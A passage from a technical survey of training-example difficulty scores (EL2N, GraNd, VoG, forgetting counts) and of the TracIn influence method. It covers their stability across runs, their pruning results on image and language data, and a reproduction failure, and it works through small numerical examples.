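Suppose there are three classes and the first is the true one. Predicted probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give an error of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and an EL2N score of √0.14, or 0.37. Probabilities of (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) give an error of (−0.95, 0.9, 0.05) and a score of 1.31. The maximum is √2, or 1.41, when the network puts all its probability on one wrong class. Cross-entropy is unbounded, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average of losses but not an average of EL2N scores. EL2N also depends on how the network divides probability among the wrong classes. With 0.4 on the true class, the score is 0.85 if the rest is all on one wrong class and 0.73 if two share it equally, but the cross-entropy loss is the same.

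Paul and colleagues support the assumption about right angles by citing earlier measurements in which the average logit gradients of different classes were nearly orthogonal throughout training. Their own results suggest that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs.

The assumption about equal lengths fails more easily. In the toy classifier, each logit gradient has the same length as the picture, which is 2.24 for (2, 1) and 1.41 for (1, 1). When both are labelled "cat", GraNd ranks (2, 1) as harder (1.19 versus 1.00), while EL2N ranks (1, 1) as harder (0.71 versus 0.53). A gradient can be long because the model's error is large or because the input values are large, and EL2N measures only the error.

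EL2N seems to be useful because it measures the model's error. In an appendix, Paul and colleagues pruned half of CIFAR-10 using three scores that ignore the label, including the total squared length of the logit gradients. None of the three did significantly better than random selection, but EL2N scores computed at epoch 20 did.

*Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) reports that GraNd needs an additional forward and backward pass per example for every epoch scored, while EL2N uses predictions already logged during training. The paper writes GraNd with a squared norm, the quantity behind self-influence. Squaring can change the ranking when scores are averaged over runs. An example with gradient norms of 1 and 3 in two runs has a lower mean than one with norms of 2.1 in both, but a higher mean square.

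### Removing the easy half of a dataset

Paul and colleagues tested the scores by discarding the lowest-scoring images and training on the rest. They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger collection with 180,000 training images. Each score was averaged over ten runs, and EL2N was usually computed at epoch 20 of 200. They then trained four new networks from different starting points on the remaining images and reported the mean accuracy.

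"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" used EL2N to remove half of CIFAR-10, and accuracy rose slightly. For removing a quarter of CIFAR-100, the paper's introduction reports a 1% drop in accuracy, while its list of contributions, which refers specifically to EL2N, reports no loss. EL2N scores computed early in training did about as well as forgetting scores, which count how often a network loses a correct answer over a whole run.

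The experiments show that much of the data was unnecessary, but they did not shorten training. Paul and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so a network trained on half the images saw each of them twice as often. Scoring required additional training, since ten runs of 20 epochs take as much training as one full run of 200. Using fewer runs is risky, because pruning with scores from a single network worked less well than pruning with the ten-run average.

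Computing the scores is easier to justify if other models can reuse them. ResNet-18 scores worked as well for pruning the training data of a VGG-13, a network with a different design, as the VGG-13's own scores did. Paul and colleagues also averaged scores over nine runs from a search for good training settings, which a developer might do anyway, and these worked as well as scores from nine runs with the best settings.

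### Why the hardest examples are not the best ones

A subset of the training data can give better accuracy if it leaves out the highest-scoring images. Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N at epoch 10 and trained on a window covering 40% of the ranking. Accuracy rose as they moved the window towards harder images, but the best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, or 1% of the training set. When they randomised 10% of the labels, the best window left out more of the highest-scoring images.

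Mislabelled examples are concentrated among the highest scores because a network that has learned a class from its correctly labelled members will give high probability to the true class instead of the wrong label. For the earlier prediction (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), EL2N is 0.12 if the label is the second class. If someone has mislabelled the same image as the first class, the same prediction gives a score of 1.31. Paul and colleagues found that images with randomised labels tended to score higher than the others, and that an image's score tended to rise when they corrupted its label.

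Paul and colleagues also looked for signs that networks stop making progress on such images. For groups of 100 images with similar scores, they measured how much the dot products between logit gradients changed from one epoch to the next. The dot products changed faster in groups with higher scores, but with noisy labels the rate of change dropped sharply in the highest-scoring groups. They suggest that these examples may be too difficult to learn because they are either mislabelled or unrepresentative.

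The top of the ranking also contains valid but unusual photographs, which are lost when the highest scorers are removed. When Paul and colleagues kept 50% of the clean data instead of 40%, leaving out the highest scorers no longer helped. They recommend choosing both ends of the window using accuracy on separate validation data.

Accuracy fell sharply when they kept only a small fraction of the data, made up of the highest scorers. They attribute this to the remaining images no longer covering the kinds of image in the test set. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 car photographs show an ordinary side view and score around 0.1, while 1,000 show odd angles and score around 0.8. Keeping the top half preserves all the odd angles and 4,000 side views, but keeping the top tenth leaves no side views, even though nine out of ten test photographs may show one. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) analyses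 the same problem as a shift in the data distribution. In its experiments with GraNd on artificial data, calibrating the pruned set to correct the shift eliminated the loss of performance once enough data remained.

Which examples help also depends on the stage of training, and easy images that are redundant over a whole run can be the most useful ones at its beginning. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) searched for small subnetworks that reach the full network's accuracy when trained separately. The search succeeds only if the full network has first trained for a few hundred steps. On CIFAR-10, 200 early steps on the easiest images, those with the lowest EL2N, worked as well as 400 steps on all the data. Early training on the hardest images made the subnetworks worse.

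### The result that came from a loading error

In the version of the paper published at NeurIPS in 2021, Paul and colleagues also reported that GraNd worked at initialisation, before any training. Training on subsets chosen using scores averaged over untrained networks gave accuracy "significantly better than random", and in some cases competitive with training on all the data. This was remarkable, as they noted. An untrained network's parameters contain no information about the labels, so in theory its average GraNd score cannot depend on the labels. The result implied that random networks could identify the important images from their pixels alone.

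Kirsch (2023), in *Does ‘Deep Learning on a Data Diet’ Reproduce?*, could not reproduce this result on CIFAR-10. Pruning by GraNd at initialisation did no better than random pruning, both in an updated version of the original code and in a new PyTorch implementation.

Kirsch traced the difference to a bug in the checkpoint-restoring code of Flax, the library that the original code used to save and reload networks. The Flax developers fixed the bug in April 2021, before the paper appeared at the conference, but Paul and colleagues had used an earlier version. To score an untrained network, a program has to load the parameters saved at step 0. If it loads parameters from another step instead, it can still run normally and label the results "initialisation". Scores from networks that had already started training would explain the apparent success, because Kirsch confirmed that both GraNd and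 EL2N give useful pruning signals at later epochs.

Kirsch also found that the true GraNd score at initialisation correlates strongly with the norm, or length, of the input. This can happen in a linear classifier, for example, because the gradient norm is the error norm multiplied by a factor proportional to the input norm. If an untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, the error norm is about 0.95 for every image, whatever its label, so only the input norm distinguishes the images. Paul and colleagues had shifted and scaled the colours so that the average was zero. A large norm therefore means that an image's colours are far from average, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to classify. Kirsch tested the input norm as a pruning score, and it did no better than random pruning either.

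Paul and colleagues then issued a revised paper that supersedes the conference version. In a notice on the first page, they credit Kirsch, state that the initialisation scores "were miscalculated" and call the conclusions drawn from them erroneous. The main text now reports that these scores "do not perform well". But the discussion still describes pruning as possible "sometimes even at initialization", and an appendix still presents a benefit from averaging initialisation scores over ten networks. These uncorrected passages are unreliable. The results for EL2N a few epochs into training do not depend on the faulty scores.

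### Larger datasets

The advantage over random pruning has not carried over well to larger image collections. *Adaptive Dataset Quantization* (2025) compares methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training on all the data gave 95.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.54% on ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy after pruning, in per cent. The last column uses CCS, which divides the examples into bands by EL2N score and draws from both easy and hard bands.

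| Data removed | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, EL2N | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, EL2N | ImageNet, CCS with EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.40 | 94.80 | 70.34 | 67.17 | 68.95 |
| 75% | 89.37 | 80.68 | 63.28 | 40.87 | 64.45 |
| 87.5% | 80.15 | 35.19 | 53.34 | 15.99 | 57.94 |
| 93.75% | 77.04 | 21.31 | 50.32 | 11.69 | 45.19 |

EL2N beats random pruning only when removing half of CIFAR-10, and accuracy is still 0.65 points lower than with the full data. On ImageNet it is worse than random at every pruning level. Removing half of CIFAR-100 by EL2N gave 68.10% accuracy, against 71.07% for random removal, so the good result from removing a quarter of that dataset does not hold at half. CCS recovers most of the loss on ImageNet, which supports the coverage explanation, but it beats random pruning at only two of the four levels.

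### Language models

Like VoG, EL2N needs a rule for combining tokens before it can score generated text. *When Less is More* (2023) treats each next token as a classification over the whole vocabulary, computes the error norm at every position, and averages over the text. A high score does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. If ten continuations of a sentence are equally likely and the model gives each a probability of 0.1, no model could predict better, but the score at that position is still 0.95, as high as for an untrained ten-class classifier.

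Early studies with BERT did not face this problem because they classified whole texts, but their results were mixed. *BERT on a Data Diet* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2022) found that removing a small share of the examples with the highest GraNd or EL2N scores could raise test accuracy above that of the full dataset. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, removing the 5% to 25% of posts with the highest EL2N scores worked about as well as removing the same number at random. Removing more than that deleted most of the sexist posts, which were the minority class, and performance fell. Removing the easy posts preserved the minority class but still did no better than random removal.

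In *Speculative Coreset Selection for Task-Specific Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three generative models, Gemma-7b, Llama-2-13b and Mistral-Nemo, to answer biology questions, summarise dialogues and translate between Kazakh and English. They removed between 20% and 90% of the data and scored the overlap between the models' outputs and reference texts from 0 to 100. The models have 7 to 13 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards.

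On the first two tasks, EL2N scored within two points of random removal, more often above it than below. On translation it did much worse. With 90% of the data removed, Llama-2-13b scored 52.1 after random removal, 42.8 after pruning by EL2N and 35.5 by GraNd. CCS reached 53.6 using the same EL2N scores, so the scores were of some use once the selection included easy examples.

EL2N did not save time in these experiments either. For Llama-2-13b on the translation data, selection took 14.0 hours with GraNd and 15.4 hours with EL2N. Both figures include fine-tuning the model to obtain the scores, which probably took most of the time.

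More recent work on language models also gives reason to distrust raw gradient size. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) selects examples by how much their gradients shrink during training, and the variant that used only the raw drop performed worst of those it compared. The drop is a different quantity from GraNd, but it has the same weakness if gradient size varies for reasons unrelated to an example's value.

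### Short texts and long gradients

For text, one such reason is length. Software usually averages the loss over a response's tokens, so the example's gradient is the average of its token gradients. Suppose the token gradients all have norm 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The average of $n$ of them has norm $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for a response of four tokens and 0.1 for one of a hundred. The short response would get a GraNd score five times as high, although every token in both is equally difficult for the model. If the software summed the token losses instead, the norms would be 2 and 10, and the long response would score higher.

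EL2N avoids this effect because it averages error sizes, which cannot cancel. But an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so short texts should still be overrepresented at both ends of an EL2N ranking.

*LearnAlign* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer responses had smaller gradient norms in models trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, with answers checked automatically. Selecting training problems by unnormalised gradients led to much shorter responses and a worse model. The researchers therefore divided each gradient by its norm and multiplied it by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. This weight is highest for problems that the model solves half the time. With 1,000 problems selected this way from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, a small model reached 77.5% accuracy. Without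 the weight, it reached 75.6%, the same as with randomly chosen problems.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found the same bias when they estimated which harmless-looking examples would weaken a model's safety training. Without normalisation, examples with short responses tended to get higher risk scores, even though they did not always do more damage. Wang and colleagues also divided each example's update by its norm. This would not work for GraNd, because every gradient would then have a norm of 1 and every example would get the same score.

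Comparing gradient directions instead of sizes may not remove the effect of text length. *DeGMatch* (2026) finds that, among long reasoning texts, longer ones tend to have gradients closer to the average direction of the whole collection, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65. The paper treats this as consistent with an effect of length but doesn't claim that length is the only cause. A method that favours gradients close to the average direction could therefore favour long texts, whereas one based on raw gradient size favours short ones.

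## Whether difficulty scores repeat, agree and find the right examples

Besides difficulty and text length, chance can change an example's score. If an image ranks among the hardest in one training run and in the middle of the list in the next, we can learn little about the image from its rank.

### What the stability figures for VoG leave out

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether VoG scores repeat when networks are trained from different starting points or with different batch sizes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks from ten starting points and measured the standard deviation of each image's score across the networks. The average over 50,000 images was $3.81 \times 10^{-9}$, which they call negligible. It was $9.6 \times 10^{-6}$ on CIFAR-100, and $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ for five CIFAR-10 networks trained with different batch sizes.

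These numbers can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the scores. Suppose a program stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Every slope becomes 255 times smaller, and every raw VoG score about 65,000 times smaller. The deviation between runs shrinks by the same factor as the scores, but the ranking is as unstable as before. For the ranking to be stable, the deviation has to be small compared with the differences between images' scores, which Agarwal and colleagues do not report for this experiment.

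In the shuffled-label experiment, the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images had a mean score of 0.62, but a deviation of $3.81 \times 10^{-9}$ is not believable on that scale. Single-precision numbers near 0.62 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, and scores from separately trained networks will not agree more closely than that. The stability figures probably come from raw scores on a much smaller scale, where the same deviation could be 1% of the typical difference between images or larger than the difference itself. The deviation across batch sizes is about 5,000 times the deviation across starting points, so either batch size has an enormous effect on the scores or these two figures are on different scales as well.

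For the other test, Agarwal and colleagues trained five CIFAR-10 networks and plotted the error rate at each percentile of the VoG ranking. They found that the five curves were similar and concluded that the ranking is stable. But different rankings can produce similar curves. For example, with four test images, A, B, C and D, one network could misclassify A and give A and B the highest scores, while another misclassifies D and gives C and D the highest scores. Both networks would have an error rate of 50% in the harder half and 0% in the easier half, so their curves would be identical even though every image switched halves. The experiment shows that images with high VoG were misclassified more often in every run, but they could be different images each time.

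### How far ranks move between runs

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok and colleagues trained 40 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and computed VoG, GraNd, EL2N and several other scores for the training images in each run. They averaged each score over five runs, did the same with another five, and compared how the two averages ranked the images.

Depending on the score, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. The upper end of the 95% interval for the shift was between 10% and 40% of the dataset. Between 5% and 20% of the images switched between the easy half and the hard half of the ranking. If two rankings were unrelated, the median shift would be about 29% and half the images would switch halves. Five-run averages therefore contain a lot of information about difficulty, but the exact position of one image is unreliable.

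Harder images' scores generally varied more between runs, but easy images changed rank too. How far an image moves in the ranking depends on how much its score varies compared with the gaps between neighbouring scores. If an easy image's score varies by 0.01 and its neighbours are 0.001 apart, it will move by about ten places. So will a hard image whose score varies by 0.1 and whose neighbours are 0.01 apart. Kwok and colleagues found the same pattern across types of difficulty score, as those that varied least between runs also tended to place examples closest together.

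### Forgetting scores, in 2018 and 2026

An older score seems to repeat much better. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network classified an example correctly and then got it wrong the next time it came up in training. They ranked examples the network never learned as the most forgotten. On CIFAR-10, the counts from two runs had an average correlation of 0.892, and the totals from two sets of five runs had a correlation of 0.976. In all five runs they compared, the network never forgot a shared set of 15,628 images (31% of the training set) after learning them.

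The rise from 0.892 to 0.976 is what one would expect if each run added independent noise to a fixed difficulty. In that case, when single runs have a correlation of $r$, averages over $k$ runs have a correlation of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.892$ and $k = 5$, this gives 0.976.

Even with a correlation of 0.976, if the scores were normally distributed, about 7% of the images would be in the harder half under one set of scores and the easier half under the other. That is 3,500 images in CIFAR-10, which is within the range that Kwok and colleagues found. By the same calculation, their range of 5% to 20% corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.99 down to 0.81. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two papers comes from one reporting correlations and the other reporting how many images changed halves.

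Forgetting scores repeat less well in more recent experiments with pretrained networks. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two image networks on 2,064 retinal scans and on 11,788 photographs of birds. They trained each network ten times on each dataset, keeping the training set fixed. The rank correlation between two runs' forgetting counts was 0.37 to 0.56. They also estimated how fast the network forgot each image by fitting a curve to that image's record of right and wrong answers. The correlation for these rates was 0.37 to 0.59.

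Part of the drop probably comes from having fewer forgetting events to count. Once these pretrained networks had classified an image correctly, they never forgot it in 55% to 77% of cases, so most images tie at zero and chance decides much of the order among the rest. If the formula for averages applies here, a correlation of 0.37 between single runs would rise to about 0.75 between two five-run averages, and reaching 0.95 would take about 32 runs per average. With the correlation from 2018, three runs per average would be enough.

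An earlier version of the same study wrongly concluded that forgetting does not repeat. Its code matched images across runs by row number, but each run had drawn a different training set, so the same row usually held different images. This gave correlations of 0.002 to 0.137, and the code produced no error message or implausible value. When Daga and Ramu matched the images by file name instead, the correlations rose to between 0.35 and 0.53.

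### Do different scores rank examples alike?

Kwok and colleagues compared ten scores, including VoG, GraNd, EL2N, forgetting counts, and loss and accuracy averaged over training. They averaged the scores over 40 runs where they could. Most pairs of scores had high rank correlations, and the lowest was above 0.6. They then used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of the scores that account for as much of their variation as possible. One combination, with nearly equal weight on every score, accounted for about 85% of the variation, and they interpret it as a common notion of difficulty.

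If all ten scores were equally correlated with one another, a share of 85% would correspond to a correlation of 0.83 for each pair. Scores this similar may well be interchangeable for splitting a dataset roughly in half, but they are less so for an auditor who reviews only the top tenth of images. With normally distributed scores, two rankings with a correlation of 0.83 would share only about 60% of the images in their top tenths, so about 40% of the images the auditor sees would depend on which score was used.

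The common component also arises partly because loss, accuracy, forgetting counts and EL2N are all calculated from the same predicted probabilities. VoG does not use these probabilities, and it was one of four scores that contributed distinct variation, together about 10% of the total. Nobody has shown that VoG's share of this variation is a useful kind of difficulty. It could also reflect something such as image contrast, which affects the gradients but not the predictions.

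Averaging over runs almost always increased the agreement between scores, but Kwok and colleagues name gradient-based scores as an exception. GraNd from one run predicted EL2N from that same run better than GraNd averaged over many runs did. The same happened with other closely related pairs, such as loss and accuracy. This is probably because chance differences between runs affect both scores in the same way. If a network happens to be slow to learn cats, its cat images will have high GraNd and high EL2N at epoch 20, but the average over 40 networks will not show this. So when an image has high GraNd and high EL2N in a single run, the agreement is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems.

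Combining scores does not replace repeated training either. Kwok and colleagues used the common component as a score, and its ranks moved between runs about as much as those of a typical single score. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* suggests combining detectors because they pick up slightly different signals. A combination might therefore find more kinds of problem, but reducing the noise still takes more runs.

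### The same data in a different network

Difficulty also depends on the network. Kwok and colleagues found that the average scores of many CIFAR-10 images differed significantly between network designs, even after accounting for variation between runs. Switching from a ResNet to a VGG, an older design without shortcut connections between layers, generally changed the scores more than making a ResNet deeper. For most of the difficulty scores they tried, a simple classifier could tell VGG-16 from ResNet-20 without error using the scores of just eight images. These eight images looked harder than the eight whose scores depended least on the network.

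Daga and Ramu found larger differences between ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, a transformer. The correlation between the two networks' forgetting rates was 0.30 on the retinal scans and 0.19 on the birds, well below the correlations between runs of the same network. DeiT-Small had also trained for fewer epochs, but the gap remained when they cut all runs to the same length. On the birds, a difference in batch size may explain some of the gap.

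The two networks' rankings matched best for the most forgotten images. About 45% of the images in one network's top tenth were also in the other's for the scans, and about 25% for the birds, compared with 10% by chance. These percentages are converted from the Jaccard index that Daga and Ramu report, which is the number of images in both lists divided by the number in at least one list.

Scores from one network can still be useful for another if the task needs only a rough division, such as separating out the clearly easy images. Toneva and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 and removed the 30% that it forgot least. A much larger WideResNet trained on the rest performed almost as well as one trained on the full dataset.

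### Which hard examples the scores find

A difficulty score could rank examples the same way every time and still pick out the wrong ones. Seedat and colleagues tested whether scores pick out the right examples with H-CAT, a benchmark that makes some examples hard in a known way and checks whether a score identifies them. They compared 13 methods on eight types of hardness, in more than 14,000 combinations of method, data, network and random seed. Most experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 because these datasets have few label errors of their own.

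They assigned wrong labels at random, by class or by picture, so that a handwritten 1 might get the label 7. They also added noise to images, changed their texture, or replaced them with images from the other dataset. To make atypical images, they zoomed in on the picture or shifted it so that part was cut off. Up to half of the examples were hard in the tests with wrong labels and altered images, and up to a quarter in the tests with unrelated or atypical images.

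Randomly wrong labels and unrelated images were the easiest to find, while atypical images and plausible wrong labels were much harder. The difficulty with atypical images is a particular problem for VoG, because only sample pictures support the claim that it finds unusual viewpoints. A plausible wrong label is hard to find because the network already gives it some probability. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a car a probability of 0.7 for "car" and 0.3 for "truck". The EL2N score is 1.26 if the label is "dog" but only 0.99 if it is "truck".

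The best methods overall followed the network's output during training. Data Maps and Data-IQ average the probability of the labelled class over the epochs, and AUM (area under the margin) averages the gap between the labelled class's logit and the highest other logit. Gradient methods such as GraNd did well when few examples were hard, but fell behind simpler methods that need less computation as the share of hard examples grew. Methods of the same type did not differ significantly, so choosing between VoG and GraNd matters less than choosing between gradient and confidence methods. The main findings also held on a set of chest X-rays whose labels several radiologists had checked.

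When Seedat and colleagues retrained the network on the same data, the confidence and margin methods also gave the most repeatable rankings, along with methods based on loss and on an image's distance from the average of its class. Rankings from VoG and GraNd repeated less well, which is further reason to doubt the tiny deviations reported for VoG.

The benchmark may still understate how well the gradient scores can perform. Seedat and colleagues left out methods that need repeated training, so their GraNd scores presumably come from one run, whereas Paul and colleagues averaged ten. Seedat and colleagues also trained for only 10 or 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001, while the original VoG experiments on CIFAR-10 lasted 350 epochs. VoG from early checkpoints can rank easy images as hard, and a run this short may produce only early checkpoints. The VoG formula in their appendix also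 averages standard deviations instead of variances, which can change how examples rank.

### Why confidence works better than gradient size

Seedat and colleagues do not test why the confidence methods did better, but it is probably partly because these methods use the whole training run. Suppose the probability of the labelled class at four checkpoints is 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95 for a correctly labelled image, and 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.9 for a mislabelled one that the network eventually memorises. The averages are 0.71 and 0.30, so the mislabelled image stands out, even though the two probabilities are almost the same at the last checkpoint. By contrast, GraNd depends on when it is measured, and VoG uses the label only to choose a logit.

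The share of hard examples matters because a network trained on many wrong labels assigns lower probability to the right ones. For example, a ten-class network might learn the classes and the overall rate of random label errors without memorising any individual label. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The table shows the resulting scores.

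| Labels that are wrong | EL2N, correct label | EL2N, wrong label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.34 | 12.7 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1.08 | 2.0 |

All methods lose some contrast in this way, but GraNd is also affected by the length of the logit gradients, which varies between images for reasons unrelated to the label. GraNd is roughly the EL2N score multiplied by this length, while confidence does not include this factor. With 10% wrong labels, a correctly labelled image would need logit gradients almost 13 times as long as those of a mislabelled image to score higher. With 50% wrong labels, they would only need to be just over twice as long.

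Seedat and colleagues advise using difficulty scores only when hard examples are a small share of the data. Results on their main measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, are also hard to compare when that share changes, because a random ranking scores about 0.1 when 10% of the examples are hard and 0.5 when half are. A result of 0.6 is good in the first case but poor in the second.

Gradient scores responded more strongly than probability-based scores to the severity of a change. When Seedat and colleagues zoomed in by a factor of 10 instead of 2, or added more noise, every method's score moved toward "harder", and the gradient and loss scores changed by the largest percentages. Probability-based scores have less room to change because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Gradient scores might therefore be useful for ranking examples already known to be hard.

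VoG-like scores may also do better outside image networks. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* found promising results on text and tabular data for AUM and a version of VoG based on softmax probabilities, even with a linear model and decision trees. Forgetting scores did poorly on this data, though the paper notes that its settings may have been wrong for them.

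### Difficulty labels for language models

Training language models by reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness. Developers often judge a problem's difficulty by how often the model solves it, and because the model's answers vary, the label can change even if the model does not. Suppose a problem counts as hard when the model solves it at most 10% of the time. With eight attempts, this means the model must fail all eight. If its true success rate is exactly 10%, it will do so 43% of the time, so two evaluations would disagree about the problem roughly half the time.

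Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, measured this effect with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 1,023 mathematics problems. They re-examined problems that earlier researchers had called unlearnable because the model sometimes solved them but hardly improved on them in training. The published rule took 292 hard problems and excluded any that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, which left 74. Excluding only those that earned no reward in all five runs left 228. Sets based on a single run contained 145 to 150 problems, so the rule for combining runs mattered far more than the choice of run.

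Much of the remaining disagreement came from sampling. With 32 attempts per problem, the sets of hard problems from separately trained models had a Jaccard index of 0.75, and evaluating the same model twice gave only 0.80. Chakma and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem, although this number depends on how many problems lie near the threshold.

Sampling also affected the gradients. The earlier researchers had attributed slow learning to hard problems' gradients being less similar to one another than easy problems' gradients. But each problem's gradient was an average over its correct answers. Hard problems had a median of 8 correct answers and easy ones 65, so the hard problems' gradients were noisier. When Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct answers for every problem, the ratio of easy problems' gradient similarity to hard problems' fell from 2.3 to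 1.5. This comparison leaves out the hardest problems, which had fewer than 11 correct answers, so the size of the true difference is still uncertain.

### When a noisy ranking is good enough

These unstable labels had little visible effect on training. Chakma and colleagues removed hard problems using two similar rules, which discarded 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. They trained five models under each rule, and accuracy on new problems differed by less than one percentage point between the rules. The experiment was too small to measure such a difference precisely, so the rules may not be equivalent.

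This is because the examples that cross the threshold between runs are mostly those near it, which are similar in difficulty. Swapping one for another should make little difference to a model trained on thousands of examples.

The same defence applies to human inspection. Suppose two training runs each give an inspector a list of 5,000 images, with only 3,000 images on both lists. If 45% of the images on each list have wrong labels, the inspector finds 2,250 errors with either list. Inspection is useful as long as each run's list contains many errors, and the error curves from Agarwal and colleagues are at least evidence of this kind. An inspector with time for several rounds could even benefit from the differences, because a second run may list errors that the first one missed.

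A stable score is not necessarily useful, either. Daga and Ramu used their forgetting rates to show the network fragile images more often, up to 28 times as often as others. Neither this nor the other sampling schemes they tried improved significantly on uniform sampling in any of 48 comparisons. With three runs per scheme, they could detect only accuracy differences of about four percentage points or more, so a smaller benefit is possible. They suggest that the extra repetition had little to add because the network already relearned a forgotten image by the next epoch about half the time or more.

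The defence does not apply to decisions about individual examples. A hospital that automatically deletes every scan scoring above a threshold may delete a particular patient's scan after one training run and keep it after another. Choosing the threshold also requires a set of examples with labels known to be correct, which *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* calls a fundamental flaw of automatic filtering. An inspector can avoid choosing a threshold by checking the highest-scoring scans first and stopping when time runs out.

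## TracIn: adding up gradient products along a training run

Difficulty scores describe training examples one at a time, so a hospital can't use them to find which training scans led its model to misread a particular patient's scan. Pruthi and colleagues designed TracIn for questions like this. It follows the loss on one test example through a single training run and attributes each change to the training example that produced it. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as credit for the work an example actually did during training, unlike measures based on what would have happened without the example.

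The version in common use approximates this idea in several stages. Each stage makes the calculation cheaper but adds an assumption.

### Crediting each step to one example

Suppose every training step uses a single example. The idealised score $I_{\text{share}}(z,z')$ is then the total fall in the loss on the test example $z'$ over all the steps that used the training example $z$.

We can compute this by hand for a linear model that multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results to make a prediction. The loss is half the squared error, both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Training example A has input (1, 0) and target 1. Training example B has input (1, 1) and target −1. The test example has input (1, 0.5) and target 1.

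The model initially predicts 0 for every input, so the test loss is 0.5. For this loss, an example's gradient is its error (the prediction minus the target) multiplied by its input. A's error is −1 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so a step on A moves the weights to (0.1, 0). The test prediction rises to 0.1 and the test loss falls to 0.405.

The next step uses B. The model now predicts 0.1 for B, whose target is −1, so the error is 1.1 and the gradient is (1.1, 1.1). The step moves the weights to (−0.01, −0.11). The test prediction drops to −0.065 and the test loss rises to 0.567.

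A's score is therefore 0.095 and B's is −0.162. Pruthi and colleagues call a training example with a positive score a *proponent* and one with a negative score an *opponent*, so A is a proponent of this test example and B is an opponent. The two scores sum to −0.067, which equals the starting loss of 0.500 minus the final loss of 0.567.

Pruthi and colleagues prove that this always happens. Each step belongs to one example, so adding the scores of all $n$ training examples counts every step once:

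$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}I_{\text{share}}(z_i,z')=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\big]=\ell(w_0,z')-\ell(w_T,z')$$

Every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last losses remain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the same proof with the opposite sign. Its idealised score is negative for a proponent, but its gradient version is positive, so it helps to check the sign convention before comparing numbers.

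The lemma is useful for accounting, but it would hold even if the parameters moved at random after each example, so it doesn't show whether an example deserves its credit. The credit makes sense only if the example caused the step, as in plain SGD. With momentum, for instance, a step also contains gradients from earlier examples.

Pruthi and colleagues advise users to inspect enough influential examples to account for the loss on the test example. This works less well when the effects of proponents and opponents cancel out. If we keep alternating between A and B for 200 passes, the model fits both almost perfectly, with weights close to (1, −2). Its test prediction is then 0 again, and the test loss is back at 0.5. Over the whole run, A's steps lowered the test loss by a total of 3.25 and B's steps raised it by 3.25. The total change is zero, so neither score can be meaningfully expressed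 as a percentage of it. The scores are also much larger than the effects of removing either example, because each example's steps undid much of the other's effect. Training without B would leave a final test loss of about 0, only 0.5 lower than with B.

### Replacing the loss change with a gradient product

To compute the idealised score, we need to know the test example during training or save the parameters at every step. We also need the test loss before and after each step. Pruthi and colleagues replace the loss change with an estimate that uses only the parameters before the step. If the step is short, the loss changes almost in a straight line along it:

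$$\ell(w_t,z')-\ell(w_{t+1},z')\approx g_t(z')\cdot(w_t-w_{t+1})$$

Here $g_t(z')$ is the gradient of the loss on $z'$ at the parameters $w_t$. In plain SGD, a step on $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta_t\,g_t(z)$. Substituting this and summing over the steps that used $z$ gives the score they call TracIn:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_{t:\;z_t=z}\eta_t\,g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z')$$

In the worked example, the test gradient at the start is (−1, −0.5). Its dot product with A's gradient is 1, and multiplying this by the learning rate gives a predicted fall of 0.100 in test loss. Before the second step, the test gradient is (−0.9, −0.45). Its dot product with B's gradient is −1.485, which gives a predicted rise of 0.149.

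| Step | Test loss before | Test loss after | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.405 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.405 | 0.567 | −0.149 | −0.162 |
| Both | 0.500 | 0.567 | −0.049 | −0.067 |

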